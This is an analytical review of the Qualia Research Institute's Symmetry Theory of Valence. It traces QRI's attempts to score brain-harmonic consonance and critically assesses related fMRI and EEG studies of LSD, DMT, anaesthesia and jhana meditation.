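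The theory can also accommodate apparent counterexamples. The Qualia Research Institute says repeated consonant music becomes dull because the brain gets bored and adds dissonance of its own. Gómez Emilsson said hot sauce is pleasurable because the burn raises the energy of the whole experience and the waves that follow feel good. A working signature could make both explanations testable. If they are right, dissonance should rise as a listener gets bored, and consonance should rise as a diner starts to enjoy the burn.

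### Building the tools

It was several years before QRI could analyse scans. Johnson recalled that after 2017 the group looked for data to test the signature, then decided to develop its theories further, hoping that good ideas would attract collaborators. It also had little money. Zuckerman (2021) wrote in *History & 2021 Strategy* that QRI had spent about $125,000 in total since its founding in 2018, most visibly on the salary of its first full-time employee, Quintin Frerichs.

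In 2020 Frerichs and Patrick Taylor got a full connectome-harmonic analysis working in-house. They had to rewrite Atasoy's method from scratch because her code wasn't open. Johnson listed King's College London, Imperial College London and the Czech National Institute of Mental Health among the partnerships that followed. In an undated set of answers from around that time, the Qualia Research Institute also mentioned work with Johns Hopkins University on scans of very pleasant states. It said it intended to verify or falsify the Symmetry Theory within five years, and to look for a new theory if it failed.

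The scoring was less advanced. In December 2020 Gómez Emilsson said that QRI was still working on the consonance algorithm and hoped to finish it soon. The following month Zuckerman reported that several analyses of fMRI data had each taken more than seven days to run. As part of a $1.5 million fundraising drive, he wanted to buy enough computing power to run them ten times faster. He also promised that QRI would seek outside reviewers for its methods and release preprints, which are papers made public before journal review.

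Some of the software did become public. Winston, Taylor and colleagues released *CHAP (Connectome Harmonic Analysis Pipeline)*, a program for computing harmonics from brain scans, hosted by the psychedelic research group at Johns Hopkins. Frerichs was one of its four creators. Johnson said in 2021 that QRI was packaging its code with a partner who didn't want to be named. CHAP fits that description, though he never identified it. The program builds a network of 59,412 points on the cortex, nearly three times as many as Atasoy used, and by default saves the 100 coarsest harmonics. It then reports how active each one is over time.

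CHAP's documentation lists no measure of consonance or dissonance, so CHAP stops just before the step Gómez Emilsson invented. Its creators called it a rough draft and warned that none of its options were guaranteed to work. By default, it ignores the strength of each connection, which Mansour's team later found to be a serious drawback.

At a 2022 conference, Winston, Taylor and colleagues presented a test of how stable the harmonics are across two scans of the same brain, a question Johnson had raised in 2018. They used repeat scans of 41 people from the Human Connectome Project. The shape of a harmonic had an average correlation of 0.64 between the same person's two sessions, compared with 0.31 between different people. They also measured how active each harmonic was at rest, with usable data from 38 people. The correlation between sessions was 0.51 for the coarsest 20 or so harmonics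 but only 0.19 for the rest, up to the 99th.

Some of that variation may be real, since people aren't in the same state at every scan. Even so, the low figure is a problem for the predictions about MDMA and stimulants, which depend on consonance among fine harmonics. A researcher would need large effects, many participants or repeated scans to detect that consonance.

### The 2021 exchange with Abby Hoskin

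Johnson presented the theory on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 and described its combination with the signature as a full empirical theory of suffering. Abby Hoskin, a doctoral student at Princeton, asked for the evidence. She proposed a basic study that would use fMRI to check whether the signature changes when people do things that make them suffer or feel at peace. She said that a positive result could change her mind, and that she found it strange that QRI was so confident without having run such a study. She added that Princeton let its researchers use the scanners for free and that QRI had team members with Princeton connections.

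Johnson answered that he had once thought testing would be that simple, but had learned how noisy scans are and how unreliable the software is. He said QRI had an algorithm but needed to validate it on audio samples before applying it to brains with much confidence. That check could help find mistakes in the code, but it couldn't show that the scoring works for brains, whose critical band nobody has measured.

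Hoskin also asked why QRI didn't use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is much cheaper than fMRI and fast enough to follow brain rhythms. Johnson replied that measuring the signature requires knowing which harmonics are active, and therefore where in the brain the activity comes from, and that EEG can't locate activity accurately enough. QRI had tried several EEG measures of coherence, or how closely signals from different places are synchronized, and found them all inadequate. Hoskin acknowledged that she didn't know enough about computing harmonics from EEG to judge this.

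In his 2020 talk, Gómez Emilsson had given another reason to distrust simple coherence. If half the electrodes pick up one rhythm and the other half pick up a slightly different one, average coherence can be high even though the two rhythms clash as badly as possible. He thought some of the worst experiences might be like this, almost perfectly regular except for a few flaws. Researchers using a crude measure would then confuse the worst states with the best. This is a good reason to be careful with EEG, but it applies equally to favourable results, including the EEG studies of meditation that Gómez Emilsson cited as support for the theory in that talk and in the forum discussion.

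Much of the argument was about why dissonance should feel bad. Hoskin pointed out that it can be useful for brain areas to fire out of step, for instance to keep similar memories apart. Johnson replied that he meant rhythms that interact strongly without fitting together, like the notes C and C sharp on a piano, not activity that is merely out of step, since unrelated rhythms may hardly affect each other. Hoskin objected that nothing showed that such rhythms feel bad in a brain just because they sound bad in music. Johnson agreed that the inference was a huge jump that deduction couldn't justify, and compared it to how physicists have successfully guessed laws of nature by looking for symmetry.

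Johnson said that QRI was working with scans from Imperial of people on MDMA, and with scans of people in jhana, a series of deep and often blissful states of concentration in Buddhist meditation. The jhana data came from Harvard and from Daniel Ingram, a meditation teacher. A new batch covered all eight jhanas and included the diffusion imaging needed to map each person's brain wiring. QRI preferred studying extreme pleasure to studying extreme suffering because the work was less distressing, and because Johnson expected pleasure to be steadier and so easier to capture with a slow scanner.

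Such scans might show whether consonance rises with bliss, but not whether dissonance rises with pain, which was what Hoskin had asked about. Deep meditation and MDMA also change much besides valence, including attention and arousal, so if the scans differed from those taken at ordinary rest, researchers couldn't tell which change caused the difference.

Johnson called the initial results "fairly promising" but didn't say what they were. He hoped to have a paper under review within six months, and acknowledged that QRI had no thoroughly analysed data to share in support of the theory. Gómez Emilsson wrote in the same discussion that QRI was testing the theory in several ways and would publish a large paper on the work.

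### After 2021

As of December 2026, QRI does not appear to have published a signature computed from a real brain scan in a paper, preprint or public code. It may have unpublished results, and the lack of a paper doesn't show that the tests failed. But the initial results Johnson described can't count as evidence while nobody outside QRI can examine them. QRI gave itself five years to verify or falsify the theory, and that period has passed.

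QRI had already begun to work on other projects. Qualia Computing's *Healing Trauma with Neural Annealing* (2021) announced talks on annealing by Frerichs at University College London and by Gómez Emilsson at the Oxford Psychedelic Society. QRI also built devices that combine light, sound and vibration to produce pleasant states. Qualia Computing's *Collecting Qualia Souvenirs* presents the Tracer Tool, which people use to recreate the trails they saw behind moving objects while on a psychedelic. The tool turns a vague description into something researchers can measure without a brain scan.

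Johnson, who had left QRI by then, thought his 2023 follow-up on the Symmetry Theory was less ambitious than his 2016 book but proposed better tests. His profile page, *Michael Johnson*, also lists a 2023 paper on what he calls vasocomputation, in which he tries to connect Buddhist descriptions of experience with theories of how the brain predicts and with physical reflexes.

Gómez Emilsson still studies some of the states that QRI once hoped to score from scans. Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026) describes QRI's latest research on jhana and 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic. The method is called "Parametrized Dynamic Phenomenology". Phenomenology is the study of how experiences feel.

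## What do other groups' studies of brain harmonics and blissful states show?

Neuroscientists outside QRI have computed brain harmonics for people on psychedelics, under anaesthesia and after severe brain injury. None of the studies discussed here scored how well the active harmonics fit together, so none tests the signature directly. They do bear on the more basic question of whether the harmonics track how people feel at all.

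These studies mostly report the energy of each harmonic. With α for the weight of harmonic k and λ for its spatial frequency:

power: Pₖ = |αₖ|

energy: Eₖ = |αₖ|² · λₖ²

At equal power, a harmonic with twice the λ has four times the energy. Energy is a property of a single harmonic, while consonance and dissonance depend on pairs. Researchers also tend to sum the energies within each of about 15 bands, from coarse to fine, and a band's total doesn't show whether two potentially dissonant harmonics were both active.

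### LSD

*Connectome-harmonic decomposition of human brain activity reveals dynamical repertoire re-organization under LSD* (Atasoy, Roseman and colleagues, 2017) is the published version of work that Gómez Emilsson had heard Atasoy present earlier that year. Volunteers received 75 micrograms of LSD into a vein on one day and a saltwater placebo on another, two weeks apart. On each day they had three seven-minute scans, the second with music. At the end of each scan they rated their simple hallucinations, complex imagery, ego dissolution (a fading sense of self), positive mood and emotional arousal (how strongly they felt emotions, good or bad).

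Twenty people took part, but the analysis covers only 12. It excludes four who moved too much, three who had problems with the sound, and one who ended the scan early because of significant anxiety. Excluding that last person was unavoidable, but a test of the signature needs bad experiences as much as good ones.

LSD raised the total energy of the harmonics, although the coarsest 200 of the 18,715 lost energy while the finer ones gained it. To relate these changes to the ratings, the team used the two scans without music, which gave 24 data points. For each person, they subtracted the energy on LSD from the energy on placebo, so a positive difference means LSD lowered the energy.

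| Rating | Harmonics | Correlation | Published p-value | Standard test, 24 points | Standard test, 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego dissolution | 1–200 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Emotional arousal | 1–200 | 0.61 | below 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.035 |
| Positive mood | 1–1,100 | 0.46 | below 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

Mood has the weakest correlation of the three. The last two columns give p-values calculated with the usual formula for a correlation. The 24 points come from 12 people scanned twice, so they aren't independent, and the right p-value probably lies between the two columns.

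Multiple testing weakens the evidence further. No single harmonic correlated significantly with any rating after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests (18,715 here). Atasoy and colleagues don't mention a correction for the ranges of harmonics. Five ratings and two ranges already make ten possible tests, which would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.005. The correlation with emotional arousal would pass if the 24 points were independent, the one with ego dissolution would be borderline, and the one with mood would fail.

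The direction of the mood result is also puzzling. The team concluded that a good mood requires less energy in harmonics 1 to 200 and more in harmonics 201 to 1,100. But given how they defined the difference, a positive correlation means that mood was better in people whose energy across the whole range fell more, or rose less. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, and one of the two may have the wrong sign.

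They also compared the ratings directly with well-known brain networks and found no significant links. They then re-expressed both the ratings and the network changes as correlations with 200 harmonics, and obtained p-values below 10⁻¹⁵, including one for positive mood. This step turned 24 data points into 200 without adding any people, so those p-values greatly overstate the evidence.

In one part of the analysis, the team measured how closely the strengths of pairs of harmonics rose and fell together. LSD reduced this co-activation among the coarsest harmonics but increased it across the spectrum as a whole. The team took the increase as a sign that LSD reorganises brain activity rather than simply making it random, which is close to Gómez Emilsson's argument that entropy can rise without noise. But co-activated harmonics aren't necessarily consonant. If a pianist plays C and C sharp together,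 first loudly and then softly, the strengths of the two notes change together, but the notes still clash.

The Symmetry Theory does not predict that coarse harmonics should weaken or that this should accompany ego dissolution. According to the theory, mood depends on how the parts of an experience fit together, and the total energy in a range of harmonics is a poor measure of that fit. In his 2020 talk, three years after the paper appeared, Gómez Emilsson still said that psychedelics give all of the harmonics more energy.

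The difference matters for his prediction that psychedelics raise dissonance at every frequency. Atasoy's team found that the power of the coarse harmonics fell slightly too. The weaker harmonic in each pair limits the pair's score, so dissonance among the coarse harmonics should also fall. Their consonance could still rise, because they also pair with distant, finer harmonics, which are usually the weaker of the two and gained power on LSD.

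### DMT, ketamine and loss of consciousness

DMT is a psychedelic that, when injected, takes effect quickly and lasts for minutes instead of hours. In *N,N-dimethyltryptamine effects on connectome harmonics, subjective experience and comparative psychedelic experiences*, Vohryzek, Luppi and colleagues (2025) used this fast, short course to follow the experience as it unfolded. Of 25 people recruited, 20 completed the study and 17 had usable scans. Each scan lasted 28 minutes, and participants received an injection of DMT or placebo after the first eight. In a second session on the same day, they repeated the procedure and rated the intensity of the experience every minute.

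The pattern resembled the one for LSD. Energy fell in roughly the 100 coarsest harmonics and rose in harmonics 1,000 to 10,000. The set of active harmonics also became more diverse, which the team measured as entropy. In the minute-by-minute comparison of 14 people, diversity correlated significantly with intensity in seven, and the shift from coarse to fine harmonics correlated significantly with intensity in five. Both correlations were significant for the group as a whole. But people who described a richer experience did not show a larger rise in diversity, and nobody rated how pleasant the experience was.

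These scans were too slow to capture beating between fast brain rhythms. The team also filtered out signals faster than about one cycle every 12 seconds, a routine step for removing interference.

Luppi, Vohryzek and colleagues had already applied the method to a wider range of states in *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness* (2023). They studied 15 volunteers given the anaesthetic propofol, 20 given a low dose of ketamine, and 22 patients with severe brain injuries. Eight of the patients had shown signs of hidden awareness. Their behaviour suggested little or no consciousness, but they produced the expected brain activity when asked to imagine playing tennis or walking around their home.

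| State | Coarse harmonics | Fine harmonics |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | Less energy | More energy |
| DMT | Less energy | More energy |
| Low-dose ketamine | No marked fall | More energy |
| Propofol, enough to stop people responding | More energy | Less energy |
| Brain injury, no sign of awareness | More energy | Less energy |

Mild sedation, in which people were drowsy but awake, did not produce the propofol pattern, and neither did brain injury in the eight patients with signs of awareness. The match also held in individuals. As volunteers were anaesthetised, those whose blood levels of propofol rose more showed a larger shift in brain activity towards the pattern of the unresponsive patients (a correlation of 0.57). Among 15 people on LSD, those whose brain activity came closer to the ketamine pattern reported a more intense experience. This correlation was also 0.57, but with so few people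 the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.84.

To check that the wiring mattered, both teams shuffled the connections in the connectome and recomputed the harmonics. The consistent relationships between states broke down. This is good evidence that connectome harmonics capture something real about brain states, but it doesn't bear on the dispute between wiring and shape, because a shuffled connectome no longer resembles the shape of the cortex either.

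### Does harmonic energy follow valence?

The energy of the harmonics seems to track how conscious people are, or how strongly a drug is affecting them, more closely than how good they feel. LSD, DMT and ketamine produce similar patterns, although each can be wonderful or terrifying. Gómez Emilsson describes DMT as blissful and distressing at once. Luppi and colleagues also found a psychedelic-like pattern in people recovering from propofol anaesthesia, a state few people would call blissful. They suggested a link between this pattern and the delirium and hallucinations that sometimes occur as the anaesthetic wears off.

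Arousal is another possible explanation, since it had the strongest correlation in the LSD study. Vohryzek and colleagues recommend comparing psychedelics with stimulants such as caffeine to separate arousal from the drugs' other effects. They cite an experiment in which the stimulant methylphenidate aroused people as much as psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, but did not produce psilocybin's characteristic changes in brain function. Arousal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole psychedelic pattern, though it could explain part of it.

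Diversity is no better as a measure of valence. Gómez Emilsson expects the most blissful states to contain almost no information, which might suggest a small set of active harmonics. But Luppi's team found that the set shrinks under anaesthesia and in unresponsive patients. An unconscious person presumably feels neither good nor bad, so this doesn't contradict the Symmetry Theory. Still, an analyst who sees few active harmonics can't tell bliss from unconsciousness from that alone.

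None of this counts against the signature, because two people on the same dose of LSD could have similar energy in every band and still differ in consonance. Checking this would require knowing the strength of each individual harmonic.

### Could outsiders compute a signature from these scans?

Atasoy's team and the later groups all used harmonics from an average connectome, built from ten people who never took the drugs. In principle, an outsider could therefore use any suitable fMRI scan without mapping each participant's wiring.

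Getting the scans is harder. Atasoy and colleagues offer the LSD data on request, and the raw DMT scans are also available on request. Vohryzek and colleagues have publicly posted the data behind their main figures, but these cover only energy by band, overall diversity and intensity ratings, which are probably too coarse for scoring pairs. A related dataset, *LSD Ising modeling study dataset* (2022), is listed publicly, but its files are restricted.

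Psilocybin may be a better starting point. According to Blossom's *Psilocybin's acute and persistent brain effects*, a summary of a small drug trial, the raw scans and behavioural data of seven participants are on OpenNeuro, a public archive. Seven people are too few to confirm the signature, but enough to try out the scoring and publish all its settings before looking at how the participants felt.

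### Brain rhythms in jhana

Jhana should suit QRI's purposes well because experienced meditators can enter this blissful state without a drug and hold it. QRI's favourite evidence is *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* (Dennison, 2019), an EEG study of 29 meditators with between four and more than 40 years of experience, trained by the Samatha Trust, a British charity. Dennison, an independent researcher, reported bursts of rhythmic "spindles", very slow waves and, in some people, activity resembling an epileptic seizure, all while the meditators remained alert.

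Gómez Emilsson pointed to one recording with clean peaks at 5.6 and 11.23 hertz, almost exactly an octave apart. He called this stunning and thought it would be very surprising without the Symmetry Theory.

There is a more ordinary explanation. Any signal x(t) that repeats f times a second is a sum of waves at whole-number multiples of f:

x(t) = a₀ + a₁·cos(2πft + φ₁) + a₂·cos(2π·2f·t + φ₂) + …

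Unless the signal is a pure sine wave, it contains at least one of the higher terms. A jagged rhythm at 5.6 hertz will therefore usually produce a peak near 11.2 hertz, whether it comes from a blissful state, a seizure or a twitching muscle. Two peaks an octave apart don't show that two separate brain rhythms are in harmony. Gómez Emilsson contrasted the recording with ordinary seizures, which he said mostly lack such overtones, but a seizure with a regular, spiky rhythm would have them for the same reason.

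Dennison also acknowledges limits to the study. None of the meditators claimed complete mastery of jhana. A pilot study had found no clear EEG signature for each jhana, so he described the recordings as a series of case studies and did not rely on the meditators' views of which jhana they had reached. Gómez Emilsson nevertheless presented the recordings as examples of the first and second jhanas. Dennison had no separate control group, and he notes that an earlier EEG study of one practitioner from another jhana tradition had produced very different results.

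Fell, von Wrede and Cox (2019), from the epilepsy department at the University of Bonn, were more sceptical in their commentary on *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*. They thought the spindles were ordinary alpha waves, which run at 8 to 12 cycles a second and are strong in anyone resting with closed eyes. The slow waves looked to them like the effect of sweat on the electrodes, and some of the seizure-like bursts looked like muscle activity or a technical fault. If the 5.6-hertz rhythm belongs to those bursts, as Gómez Emilsson's description suggests, it may not come from the brain. They also pointed out that Dennison had recorded the meditators at rest but hadn't compared those recordings with the ones made during meditation.

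In *Response* (2020), Dennison objected that his critics had misread him on the spindles. He had compared them with sleep spindles and concluded that they were different enough to suggest another mechanism. That answers the charge that he had confused meditation with sleep, but he still needs a comparison with rest to show that the rhythms have anything to do with jhana.

The traditional descriptions of jhana suggest a better test. Dennison lists one-pointed attention in all four jhanas he studied. Joy drops out after the second and happiness after the third, leaving equanimity. If meditators could move through the sequence in a scanner and rate each stage, researchers could track changes in pleasure while concentration stayed high. QRI would have to say in advance how pleasant it expects the fourth jhana to be, because Gómez Emilsson counts equanimity as a form of high valence.

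### Dark rooms, metronomes and chords

If regularity is what feels good, a dark, silent room should be blissful. In October 2021, the blogger Scott Alexander discussed this puzzle as a problem for theories in which the brain tries to minimise its prediction errors, since nothing is more predictable than an empty room. He reported Gómez Emilsson's unexpected answer that sitting quietly in a dark room is great, in a post whose opening appears on the SSC Podcast (2021) page.

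Gómez Emilsson explained his reasoning in an email to Alexander, published as Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence*. He argued that how good an experience feels depends on the regularity of the inner state, not of the surroundings. A dark room normally feels bad because the brain doesn't expect to be in one, and the resulting prediction errors cause dissonance. Someone who settles in through meditation stops making those errors, and the room begins to feel wonderful. Similarly, most people prefer a symphony to a metronome because the symphony, though less regular, holds their attention, while the metronome bores them before they can become absorbed in it. Gómez Emilsson said that with enough concentration, the metronome would be more blissful.

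Alexander found this an elegant explanation of jhana. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, mentioned someone who had spent 24 hours in the dark without approaching bliss, and thought that short sessions focused on the breath might have worked better. Gómez Emilsson's account fits both bliss and its absence, because it lets us infer from how the person feels whether their inner state became regular. To test the account, researchers would need to measure the inner state independently, for example by scanning meditators in the dark while they are restless and again once they are absorbed.

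In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, *Nick Cammarata on Jhana*, Alexander wrote that he was still interested in the Symmetry Theory despite "some strong objections", because Cammarata, a meditator, found jhana intensely pleasurable but often forgot it was an option. This is hard to explain with standard models of reward, in which pleasure makes people repeat what caused it. The observation favours any theory that separates pleasure from reinforcement, not just the Symmetry Theory.

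The reply about dark rooms also weakens some of QRI's other evidence. In 2020 Gómez Emilsson cited as evidence consonant and dissonant notes, and the way an echo softens the sound of a crying baby. These examples concern the regularity of a sound, which he says is not what matters. The preference for consonant chords also has other possible explanations, such as familiarity, and Johnson himself called this kind of support only circumstantial.

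A more direct test would measure consonance among the brain's harmonics while people listen to music they enjoy. The LSD study included scans with music, and on placebo the music didn't significantly change the overall distribution of energy. But Atasoy and colleagues didn't measure consonance, and they left out the music scans when they compared energy with mood.
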